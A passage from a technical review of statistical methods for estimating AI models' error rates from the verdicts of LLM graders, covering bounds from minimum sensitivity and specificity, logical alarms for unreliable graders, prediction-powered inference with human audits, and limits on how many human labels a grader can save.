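with both limits cut off at 0 and 1. If *p* = 0.25, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, the error rate is between 16.7% and 31.3%. At the lower limit, the grader catches every error and faults 10% of right answers. At the upper limit, it catches 80% of errors and faults nothing. Every rate in between fits some permitted *s* and *t*, so no other formula can get a narrower range out of the same information.

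If *s* were exactly 0.8 and *t* exactly 0.9, the error rate would be 21.4%. The range is wide because *s* and *t* may be higher than these minimums. Evidence that *s* is also at most 0.9 and *t* at most 0.95 would narrow the range to 18.8–26.7%.

For a model that rarely errs, the lower limit is often useless, but the upper limit can still be valuable. If the same grader marks only 5% of answers as wrong, false alarms could account for all of them, so the lower limit is zero, but the error rate is at most 6.25%.

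*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied this kind of reasoning to early COVID-19 data and found that the resulting bounds already contradicted some of the bolder speculation of the time. The minimums may come from comparison with an imperfect reference. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible values of sensitivity and specificity are then linked, and that using this link gives narrower bounds than treating the two separately.

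### Three models looking for toxic text

Each grader gives its own range, and the true error rate must lie in all of them, however the graders' mistakes are related. Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or not. Here "toxic" plays the part of "wrong", and the true share was 65.0%. The three graders are now old:

| | Marked toxic | *a* | *b* | Range for the toxic share |
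|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 0.795 | 0.871 | 49.7–70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 0.662 | 0.849 | 39.1–73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 0.345 | 0.863 | 15.6–78.9% |
| All three ranges combined | | | | 49.7–70.7% |

The combined range is the same as GPT-4's alone, so the two weaker graders did not narrow it. The minimums in the table are the accuracies measured on the same 1,000 responses. When Chen and colleagues replaced these accuracies with their lower confidence limits to allow for chance error, the range widened to 46.8–74.4%.

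Many evaluators store only the number of votes each answer received. They can then use only the average share of "toxic" votes and the graders' average accuracies, which gives a range of 34.8–73.1%. This is nearly twice as wide as the range from verdicts recorded with each grader's name. A count of two doesn't show whether the votes came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo or from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, even though the first pair is much more reliable. The first pattern made up 25.0% of responses and the second 1.0%.

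For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only vote counts were available, and the range was 55.4–100%. Chen and colleagues write that named verdicts would have made the upper limit informative too, but this is uncertain. The three graders unanimously called 44.4% of the larger set toxic. On the first 1,000 responses, they were unanimous in calling a response toxic for only 26.2% of the toxic responses and 4.3% of the others. No mixture of toxic and harmless responses could produce 44.4% at those rates, so the graders must have behaved differently on the larger set.

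### Patterns of agreement

An evaluator can also calibrate a pattern of verdicts instead of a single grader. If at least a share *ρ* of the answers that every grader marks wrong are truly wrong, the error rate is at least *ρ* times the share of answers with that pattern. In the toxicity data, the graders unanimously called 18.5% of responses toxic, and the published figures imply that about 92% of those were toxic, which gives a lower limit of 17%. The responses that no grader called toxic give an upper limit of 74%. Both limits are weaker than GPT-4's because the graders were unanimous on only about half of the responses.

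The 92% would not hold for a set with fewer toxic responses, since more of the unanimous verdicts would then be false alarms. It is safer to use the pattern's frequency among truly right answers. If this is at most *α* and the pattern's overall share is *P*, then

*e* ≥ (*P* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

With *α* = 4.3%, the lower limit for the toxicity data is 14.8%. An evaluator who tries many patterns and keeps the one with the best limit also has to correct for the search, or choose the patterns before looking at the unlabelled verdicts.

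Assuming that graders are never wrong when they all agree would give a range of 18.5–65.2%. This range contains the true 65.0% only by luck, because the graders unanimously failed to flag 14.2% of the toxic responses. If 90% of the responses had been toxic, the same graders would have given an upper limit of only about 80%.

### Finding the narrowest range

Each grader's own range depends only on the total it marks wrong. The joint verdicts can narrow the range further. For each pattern *u*, let *w*(*u*) be the share of all answers that have this pattern and are truly wrong. It lies between 0 and *p*(*u*), and the error rate is the sum of *w*(*u*) over all patterns. A minimum sensitivity for one grader then becomes

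(sum of *w*(*u*) over patterns where it marks "wrong") ≥ *a* × (sum of *w*(*u*) over all patterns)

Minimum specificities give similar conditions. All of them are linear, so *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising under such conditions, finds the lowest and highest error rates that satisfy them. Narrowing this range further requires more information.

Suppose two graders each mark 25% of answers wrong, and each has a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.9. Separately, each gives the range of 16.7–31.3% found above. Together, the result depends on how often they disagree:

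| Both mark wrong | Graders disagree | Compatible error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16.7–31.3% |
| 16% | 18% | 17.5–26.7% |
| 12% | 26% | none |

Each disagreement is a mistake by one of the graders, so more disagreement leaves fewer ways for both to meet their assumed minimums. In the last row, they cannot both do so, so at least one minimum must be false. In a small test, chance could also produce an empty range. Chen and colleagues propose finding the smallest change to the observed proportions that would restore a solution, then checking whether sampling error could be that large. In the toxicity data, the linear program gave exactly the same range as GPT-4 alone.

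Repeated verdicts from one grader also contain more information than their average. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a grader marked each item five times and the true share of positive items was 65%. They assumed only that at least 70% of its verdicts on each class were correct on average. The average verdict alone limited the share to 38.3–81.2%, and the number of positive verdicts per item narrowed this to 47.9–78.4%. The per-item counts rule out a share of 80%, for example, because positive items would have to receive positive verdicts at least 70% of the time, and even the 80% of items with the most positive verdicts received them only 69% of the time.

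### Allowing for some dependence

An evaluator without known minimums might still believe that the graders' mistakes are only weakly related. For this case, Ameur and colleagues keep the three-grader formulas but add an allowance, the *dependence envelope*, which limits how far the three covariances and the third moment *T* may lie from the values that independence would produce. An error rate stays in the range if some set of positive Youden indices reproduces the observed values to within this allowance.

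The earlier example with a true error rate of 30% shows how this works. Shared mistakes had added 0.02 to each covariance and left *T* unchanged, and the independence formulas gave 35.4%. With an allowance for the covariances only, the results are:

| Allowance for each covariance | Compatible error rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% |
| 0.01 | 33.0–37.4% |
| 0.02 | 30.0–38.9% |

An allowance of 0.01 is too small, and the range misses the true value. The evaluator can't discover this from the verdicts, which fit independent graders equally well. Ameur and colleagues say the allowance must come from human labels, separate experiments, or a range the evaluator fixes in advance. If the evaluator can't justify an allowance, they advise reporting the estimate that assumes independence, with a curve showing how the range widens as the allowance grows, and not ranking any models.

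In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, the AI agents' true error rate was 47.5% (converted here, like the other figures, from success rates). The independence formulas gave 49.8%, and the envelope gave a range of 40.3–58.7%. The range contains the true rate, but Ameur and colleagues had set the allowance using the simulation's known dependence. The range is also about 18 points wide, while the independence estimate was off by only about two.

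### Listing every consistent evaluation

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses whole counts and makes no assumptions about probabilities. A possible evaluation of one grader consists of three numbers: how many answers are wrong, how many of the wrong answers the grader marked wrong, and how many of the right answers it marked right. For 1,000 answers, there are 167,668,501 possible evaluations. If the grader marked 160 answers wrong, 135,401 remain, because anywhere from 0 to 160 of the marked answers and from 0 to 840 of the others could actually be wrong.

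This list always includes the truth, whereas a single estimate may be far from it. In one test in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), the independence formulas gave plausible values but put the share of one category at 21.1% when it was 40%. However, the list can't provide an estimate because it still includes every error rate from 0 to 100%. Its main use is to show that a group of graders cannot all be good.

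Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, require every grader to judge more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones correctly. The alarm goes off if the graders can't all have met this standard, whatever the number of wrong answers. They tested the alarm on the 281 PaLM 2 traces described earlier, with Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo as graders.

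Mistral marked only 27 traces wrong, so if it caught more than half of the wrong traces, there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo passed only 47 traces, so if it passed more than half of the right ones, there were at most 93 right traces and therefore at least 188 wrong ones. The number of wrong traces can't be both at most 53 and at least 188, so at least one of the two graders fails the standard.

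The calibrated bounds lead to the same conclusion. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, the error rate is below about 19% by Mistral's verdicts and above about 67% by GPT-4 Turbo's, so the ranges do not overlap. It also follows from the counts that at least one grader was right on at most 26% of either the wrong traces or the right ones. If both graders had done better than that on both kinds of trace, Mistral's correct "wrong" verdicts and GPT-4 Turbo's correct "right" verdicts would total more than 74, but the two graders gave only 27 and 47 such verdicts, correct or not.

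#### What an alarm proves

The conclusion is certain for the answers in the test, and correlated mistakes cannot cause a false alarm. But the alarm doesn't identify the bad grader. If 50 traces were wrong, Mistral could have met the standard but GPT-4 Turbo could not. If 200 were wrong, GPT-4 Turbo could have met it but Mistral could not. The actual number was 237, and both failed, while Claude Haiku met the standard.

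The alarm shows only that no answer key would let all the graders meet the standard. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the cause could be a test that has no correct key. An evaluator who doubts a published key can treat it as one more grader, but an alarm will not show whether the key or another grader is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests that when experts disagree about an answer key, whoever publishes it should report the highest minimum accuracy that their disagreements allow. All the experts could be at least that accurate, but they may be much worse.

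#### What silence does not prove

The graders may be bad even if no alarm goes off. In the earlier trial on the same traces, Gemini Pro and Mistral each marked 27 traces as wrong and missed about nine errors in ten. Their verdicts set off no alarm, even when we account for which traces each one marked. Two traces were marked as wrong by both graders. If those were the only wrong traces, both graders would have caught every error and passed 91% of the right traces.

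Graders that always agree can never set off the alarm, whether they are all right or all wrong. Comparing verdicts answer by answer reveals some failures that totals don't. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* describes two graders that have identical totals but never choose the same label for an item. Outside knowledge about the error rate can help more. If the evaluator knew that at least 54 of the 281 traces were wrong, the alarm would go off, because neither Gemini Pro nor Mistral could have caught more than half of the wrong traces.

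### Rankings and priors

An evaluator may only need to know which model is better. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that right-or-wrong verdicts are often enough to rank models even when their error rates are not identifiable. As noted earlier, a grader that is better than chance puts models in the right order if it has the same *s* and *t* for all of them. This method uses each grader's verdicts separately, so it doesn't matter whether graders share mistakes. The result also extends to graders that favour their own answers, provided there are at least two graders and four graded models, and each grader treats all models other than itself equally.

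With three or more marks, even the ranking may not be identifiable. Suppose answers can be wrong, partly right or right, for 0, ½ or 1 point, and a grader gives these marks to two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 20% | 30% |
| Marked partly right | 58% | 40% |
| Marked right | 22% | 30% |
| True average score if the grader is perfect | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| True average score if it marks half of all right answers "partly right" | 0.62 | 0.65 |

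Model A is better if the grader is perfect, and model B is better if the grader is harsh. Grading more answers can't show which is true, because both explanations fit the same marks.

Vossler and colleagues deal with this by using priors on how good the graders are and on how much their accuracy varies between models. A prior can also turn a range of error rates into a single estimate. For the earlier range of 16.7–31.3%, weighting every sensitivity from 0.8 to 1 and every specificity from 0.9 to 1 equally gives an average of about 23.5%. An evaluator who believes the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both close to their minimums would estimate about 21%. More verdicts from the same grader can't settle this disagreement, so results are worth reporting under several priors.

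To test their method, Vossler and colleagues compared its 95% intervals for models' ranks with intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the questions and so measures only sampling error. These are the percentages of intervals that contained the true rank:

| | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | TLDR (summaries) | Omni-MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 72.2 | 89.8 | 72.9 | 54.4 |
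| Priors, same accuracy for all models | 85.2 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 56.1 |
| Priors, accuracy may vary | 85.2 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 71.9 |

The priors helped on all four datasets, but coverage stayed below 95%. Changing the prior on grader quality made little difference to the rankings, as the theory predicts for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where answers are either right or wrong. On Omni-MATH, where an answer can get one of three marks, the assumption that a grader treats all models alike mattered most. Relaxing it much further raised coverage to 90%, though the "true" ranks there came from language models marking answers against reference solutions.

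## Adding human labels

If people can check some of the answers, the evaluator can use their labels in two ways. One is to build a calibration set, measure the grader's *s* and *t* on it, and put the results into the correction formula. The other is to audit a random sample of the answers being graded. A calibration set may be reusable for other models, but an audit usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

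### Measuring the grader on a calibration set

An estimate that uses measured values of *s* and *t* is uncertain because both the number of graded answers and the number of labels are limited. Suppose the grader marks *n* answers, and the calibration set contains *m*_w wrong answers and *m*_r right ones. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

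variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *e*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*_w + (1 − *e*)²·*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*_r] / *J*²

The grader with *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.90 marked 160 of 1,000 answers wrong, which gives a corrected error rate of 10%. Estimating *s* and *t* from a calibration set of 100 wrong and 100 right answers gives a 95% interval of about ±9.7 percentage points around that rate. More than 80% of the variance comes from the uncertainty about *t*, because 90% of the model's answers are right and the grader could mark any of them wrong.

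It therefore makes sense to label more right answers than wrong ones. For accurate graders, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

*m*_w / *m*_r = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × √[(1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*)]

They suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind to get rough values of *s* and *t*, then splitting the remaining labels according to this rule. In the example, an evaluator following the rule would label about 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, which narrows the interval to ±8.4 points. An evaluator can't always follow the rule, since nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has labelled them.

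Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is a special case. Their grader has the same *s* and *t* as the one above and passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were wrong. The corrected error rate is therefore 100%, and they cut off the part of the interval above that. At less extreme error rates, their variance formula gives many more labels, about 640 at an error rate of 10%, 540 at 33% and 880 at 67%, assuming an equal split and unlimited graded answers.

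Those numbers look poor compared with using human marking alone. At an error rate of 10%, an evaluator could get an equally narrow interval by ignoring the grader and having people mark about 140 of the model's own answers.

Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrating a grader is a better use of a fixed number of human labels than estimating the error rate from them directly, assuming that the grader's verdicts are free and unlimited. For a grader with *s* = *t*, calibration can be better only if both exceed about 0.85. At 0.90, the error rate must also be between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95, between 6% and 94%. They then measured seven graders on Chatbot Arena, using people's votes as the truth. None was accurate enough for calibration to beat using the human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough,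 so the result depends on the task.

The correction removed bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and human labels for 10% of the comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the graded model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Auditing the graded answers

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labels from a random audit to correct the average verdict. If 1 stands for wrong and 0 for right, the estimate is

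(average verdict on all answers) + (average of label − verdict on the audited answers)

Suppose people label a random 200 of the 1,000 answers, with these results:

| | People mark wrong | People mark right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks wrong | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Grader marks right | 6 | 158 | 164 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The grader marked 18% of the audited answers wrong and people marked 11% wrong, so the grader's rate was 7 points too high. PPI subtracts those 7 points from the 16% of all answers that the grader marked wrong, which gives an estimate of 9%. The human labels alone would give 11%. The PPI estimate is lower because the audit happened to include too many answers that the grader had marked wrong (18%, compared with 16% of all answers).

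The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. In a random audit, the average label minus the average verdict is an unbiased estimate of the same difference over the whole set of answers. Adding the average verdict for the whole set cancels the verdicts and leaves an estimate of the average label. The same is true if a panel's combined score replaces the verdict. Errors that the graders share make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

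A bad grader can, however, make PPI worse than using no grader. In the example, the grader misgrades 12% of the answers while the model gets only 10% wrong, so the differences between labels and verdicts vary more than the labels themselves. A weighted version, PPI++, solves this by giving the verdicts a weight *λ*:

(share of audited answers people mark wrong) + *λ* × (share of all answers the grader marks wrong − share of audited answers it marks wrong)

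A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the best weight is the percentage of answers marked wrong by the grader that are truly wrong, minus the same percentage for answers it passed. In the audit, these were 44.4% and 3.7%, so the best weight is 0.41 and the estimate is 11% − 0.41 × 2 points = 10.2%. Applying the two percentages to the 160 answers marked wrong and the 840 passed gives the same result, about 102 wrong answers.

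These are the approximate 95% intervals for the example grader, with a true error rate of 10%, 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels:

| Use of the labels | Interval |
|---|---|
| Calibration set, 100 wrong and 100 right | ±9.7 points |
| Calibration set, 50 wrong and 150 right | ±8.4 points |
| Audit, ordinary PPI | ±4.6 points |
| Audit, human labels only | ±4.2 points |
| Audit, weighted PPI | ±3.7 points |

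Calculating the weight from the same labels it is applied to can cause a small bias. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by predicting each answer's mark from only the labels of other answers.

#### Auditing some answers more often

The audit doesn't have to sample every answer with the same probability, as long as the evaluator knows the probabilities. If an answer has a one in 20 chance of being in the audit, it stands for 20 such answers. Ameur and colleagues therefore average the following quantity over all answers:

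*m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/*φ*ᵢ)·(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the predicted probability that answer *i* is wrong, *φ*ᵢ is the probability that a person labels it, *R*ᵢ is 1 if a person does and 0 otherwise, and *Y*ᵢ is the human label. Since *R*ᵢ/*φ*ᵢ is 1 on average, the prediction cancels on average and leaves *Y*ᵢ, even if the predictions are poor.

The most efficient audit concentrates on uncertain answers, with *φ*ᵢ proportional to √[*m*ᵢ(1 − *m*ᵢ)]. In the example, people would label about 67 of the 160 answers marked wrong and 133 of the 840 passed, and the interval would narrow from ±3.7 to ±3.4 points. Larger gains seem to be rare. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, equal probabilities gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the ideal ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates that unequal sampling reduces the number of labels needed by up to 12.9% when a grader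 is much better on one type of item than another, but by barely 2% when the difference is moderate.

Checking the usual 95% interval as labels arrive, and stopping once it looks decisive, makes it more likely to miss the true rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated the interval after every task. It contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. Choosing which answers to label based on earlier results also requires special methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme.

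### Labels from a model with a different error rate

Lee and colleagues prefer the calibration approach despite its wider intervals, because it can still work when the labelled answers have a different error rate from the graded ones. Suppose people labelled answers from an older model with an error rate of 30%, and the evaluator wants to use those labels for a new model with an error rate of 10%. If the grader has *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.90 for both models, the result depends on what the evaluator carries over:

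| Carried over from the older model | Value | Estimate for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and *t* | 0.70 and 0.90 | 10% |
| Average of label − verdict | +2 points | 18% |
| Share truly wrong among answers marked wrong and answers passed | 75% and 12.5% | 22.5% |

Only the first estimate is right, because the other two quantities change with the error rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held *s* and *t* fixed while varying the calibration set's error rate.

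This is an argument against applying PPI to another model's labels, but it doesn't affect an audit of the new model's own answers. The calibration approach also loses its advantage if *s* and *t* differ between the models.

### Getting more precision from the same labels

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the methods when the labelled answers are a random sample of the graded ones. In large samples, weighted PPI and maximum-likelihood estimation of *e*, *s* and *t* both have the lowest possible variance. Ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and the plug-in correction has the highest. The plug-in correction uses the labels only to estimate *s* and *t*. It ignores the share of labelled answers that people marked wrong, which is itself an estimate of the error rate when the sample is random.

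In simulations with 2,000 answers, intervals from weighted PPI were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. When the grader had *s* = *t* = 0.60, the plug-in intervals were about ten times as wide as those from weighted PPI.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

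| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Weighted PPI and maximum likelihood | 27–30 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 35–44 points |
| Plug-in correction | 76–96 points |

The winning method did not clearly beat using the human labels without a grader. Each test had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The graders' Youden indices were between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information.

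Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to do better by accepting a little bias. They also fit *e*, *s* and *t* by maximum likelihood, but require *s* and the false-alarm rate, 1 − *t*, to stay within ranges that are plausible given the labelled answers. By default these are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as labels are added.

On tests of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that grouped the answers by the grader's confidence and used separate values of *s* and *t* for each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

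But if the ranges are wrong, they cause a bias that more data won't remove. When errors are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate, 1 − *t*, causes the most bias. At an error rate of 10%, being a point off on 1 − *t* causes nine times as much bias as being a point off on *s*. Shen and colleagues also derive their ranges from the same labels they use to fit the model, and their theory does not cover this reuse. Even knowing *s* and *t* exactly would narrow the interval in the earlier example only from ±3.7 to ±3.0 points.

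### Why a grader saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how many labels a grader can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts and labels, then even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of

1/(1 − *ρ*²)

For the example grader, *ρ*² is 0.24 and the factor is 1.3, so 200 labels with the grader's help are worth at most about 264 without it. Kim gives the same limit in terms of the labels a study needs. If a study would need 200 labels without a grader, it needs at least 200 × (1 − *ρ*²) with one. In Kim's example, with *ρ*² assumed to be 0.7, 65 labels and 2,000 verdicts are enough.

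Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² is at most one half when the grader is right at least half the time but misgrades at least as many answers as the graded model gets wrong. Under these conditions, a value as high as 0.7 is impossible, and using the grader saves at most half the labels.

The argument runs as follows. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is wrong, given its verdict. The variance that remains after seeing the verdicts is the average of *q*(1 − *q*). Now suppose someone guessed each answer's true mark at random, guessing "wrong" with probability *q*. The guess would be mistaken with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Dorner and colleagues show that under their assumption the average of these probabilities is at least *e*, so the remaining variance is at least *e*/2. Without the verdicts, the variance was *e*(1 − *e*), so the largest possible saving is a factor of

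*e*(1 − *e*) / (*e*/2) = 2(1 − *e*)

This is twice the graded model's accuracy, so it is 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 1.2 for one that is right 60% of the time. With the first model, a grader could reach 1.8 by marking as wrong all 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and 100 of the 900 right ones.

The limit applies even to graders that agree closely with people. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and a grader marks a random 5% of its answers wrong, the grader agrees with people on 90.5% of answers, and its naive estimate of the error rate is unbiased. But its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong, so it saves no labels. Shared mistakes can also make the limit much stricter. Suppose a grader marks two-option questions by comparing answers with its own, and the graded model correctly answers every question the grader does, plus some others. The grader then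 marks every wrong answer correct, and the largest possible saving is a factor of 1.125.

#### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which model grades could reduce the number of human labels needed, using real data from 2024. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they graded other models against the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B. The factor stayed below two, and often well below it, except when the graded model was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 graded chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for all six graded models.

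A grader's probabilities are more informative than its bare verdicts, and using them raised the savings. When Llama 3.1 405B graded a model that was five points less accurate, the savings factor slightly exceeded two, but it did not when Llama graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results changed little when each of the 57 MMLU subjects was analyzed separately. When Claude graded the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects.

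The limit is looser when grading is easier than answering, as it may be if the grader has a good reference answer. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut it by a factor of up to 20. But as models improve, a grader has to be more accurate to save the same share of labels. If a model is right 98% of the time, a grader can save more than half the labels only if it misgrades fewer than 2% of the answers.

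### Can a panel save more?

The same limit applies to any score used in place of the human label, including one that combines a panel's verdicts. A panel can therefore cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only if its combined score is more accurate than the graded model, which depends on how many mistakes the graders share.

Suppose each grader has *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.90, the model's error rate is 10%, and the evaluator makes the best possible use of the number of "wrong" votes. The next table gives the largest possible saving, first for independent mistakes and then for mistakes with a φ of 0.4 among wrong answers and among right ones. The second case uses the same beta-binomial dependence as Zhang and Martinez.

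| Graders | Independent mistakes | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.8 |

Nine graders would easily escape the limit if they were independent, but not if their errors had a realistic correlation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses the same distribution to model the accuracy of a jury's majority vote and likewise concludes that jury size matters less than how dependent the errors are. Kohli's results are also discouraging, because the panel's majority vote was less accurate than its best member on three of four datasets.

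However, Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that adding a grader to a panel never makes the best possible predictions worse. The proof assumes independent graders, but the conclusion also holds for dependent ones, because the best prediction need not use the new grader's vote.

An evaluator needs labels to learn how much weight to give each grader's vote. On four benchmarks, Li found that calibrated predictions from the full panel were better than those from the five most accurate graders. But Li used half of each benchmark for calibration, or about 175 to 1,490 labelled pairs. With that many labels, an evaluator may be able to estimate the error rate well without a grader.

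### A label-free panel against an audit

The simulation by Ameur and colleagues in which the three-grader estimate got worse as the graders became more dependent also included an audit of 10% of the tasks. These are the average distances between the estimated and true success rates:

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Three graders, least dependence | 0.0085 |
| Three graders, most dependence | 0.0343 |
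| 10% audit, across all levels of dependence | 0.0062–0.0096 |

The panel was about as good as the audit at the lowest level of dependence and much worse at the highest. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend using an audit by default whenever the budget allows for human labels, and using the panel as a secondary check.

The audit's small error depends on the number of labels as well as on auditing 10% of the answers. If an evaluator audited 100 of 1,000 answers from a model with an error rate of 10%, the weighted estimate with the example grader would be off by about two percentage points on average. A panel whose graders make nearly independent mistakes could do better. But the evaluator can reduce the audit's error by labelling more answers, whereas the panel's bias remains however many answers it grades.

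### When the labels are wrong or disputed

An audit gives an unbiased estimate of the share of answers its labellers would mark wrong, which can differ from the true error rate if the labellers make mistakes. The misclassification equation then applies to them as it does to a grader. Suppose labellers catch 90% of wrong answers and mark 3% of right answers as wrong. A model with a true error rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 11.7%, and one with a true rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 4.7%. Auditing more answers makes these estimates more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

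Mistakes that people share with the grader are particularly hard to notice. If both accept a fluent but false explanation, the human label matches the grader's verdict and the audit misses the error. PPI then corrects the estimate for the grader's other mistakes but not for this one.

One remedy is to have experts recheck a random sample of the labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any imperfect evaluator, including crowdworkers. Researchers can therefore treat ordinary human labels like a grading model's verdicts and use the experts' labels to correct them. The same limit on savings applies, so if the crowdworkers misjudge more answers than the tested model gets wrong, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

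Using human labels this way assumes that each answer has a correct mark that experts can find. Lee and colleagues also assume this, and that people either agree or resolve any disagreement by an agreed procedure. They note that if people systematically disagree, the evaluator may need to define the target as a distribution of human judgements.

The choice of definition can matter more than any statistical correction. Suppose everyone considers 60 of 1,000 answers wrong, 40% of qualified people consider another 100 wrong, and nobody objects to the rest. The error rate then depends on the rule for resolving disputes:

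| An answer counts as wrong if | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Most qualified people would mark it wrong | 6% |
| At least two of three randomly chosen people mark it wrong | 9.5% on average |
| One randomly chosen person marks it wrong | 10% on average |
| Any qualified person would mark it wrong | 16% |

None of these figures is a mistake, and more labels won't show which is the true one. A report of an error rate therefore needs to state the labelling rule: who marked the answers, how many people marked each one, and how they settled disagreements.

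## Carrying a grader's error rates from one graded model to another

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator who has measured a grader's *s* and *t* on one model's answers will want to reuse them for the next model. This works if the grader catches the same share of both models' wrong answers and passes the same share of their right ones. Lee and colleagues' calibration approach and Hui and Walter's method of pooling two graded models both depend on this assumption.

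### Why the rates differ between models

The assumption can fail even when the model's name is hidden from the grader. The earlier grader catches 95% of blatant errors and 45% of subtle ones. If half of an older model's errors are subtle, *s* is 0.70. If all of a newer model's errors are subtle, *s* falls to 0.45, although the grader still catches each kind of error at the same rate.

Differences in style can change *t* in the same way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used language models to grade customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a program checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the right state. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%. GPT-6 Sol's grades put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

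The benchmark's policy tells agents not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail ones. The program doesn't check for this, but nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for failing Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. GPT-6 Sol may have applied the policy correctly, but an evaluator who used its grades to estimate success as the program measures it would still have chosen the worse agent.

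### How wrong the shared correction can be

Ameur and colleagues derive the bias for success rates. For error rates, let *s*₀, *t*₀ and *J*₀ be the values from the calibration set, and let *s* and *t* be the grader's true values for the new model. In a large test, the corrected error rate is off by

[*e*(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − *e*)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / *J*₀

Here is an invented case in which the evaluator calibrates the grader on the older model and uses the results for both:

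| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 24% |
| *s* | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| *t* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share marked wrong | 22% | 18.4% |
| Corrected error rate | 20% | 14% |

The formula gives a bias of 0.24 × (0.45 − 0.70)/0.60, or −10 points, for the newer model. Its estimated error rate is therefore six points lower than the older model's, although its true rate is four points higher. The naive estimates also wrongly favored the newer model, by 3.6 points, and dividing by *J*₀ widened that gap to six. If the evaluator has 5,000 answers from each model and knows *s*₀ and *t*₀ exactly, the 95% interval around the six-point gap is only about ±2.6 points, which excludes the true difference.

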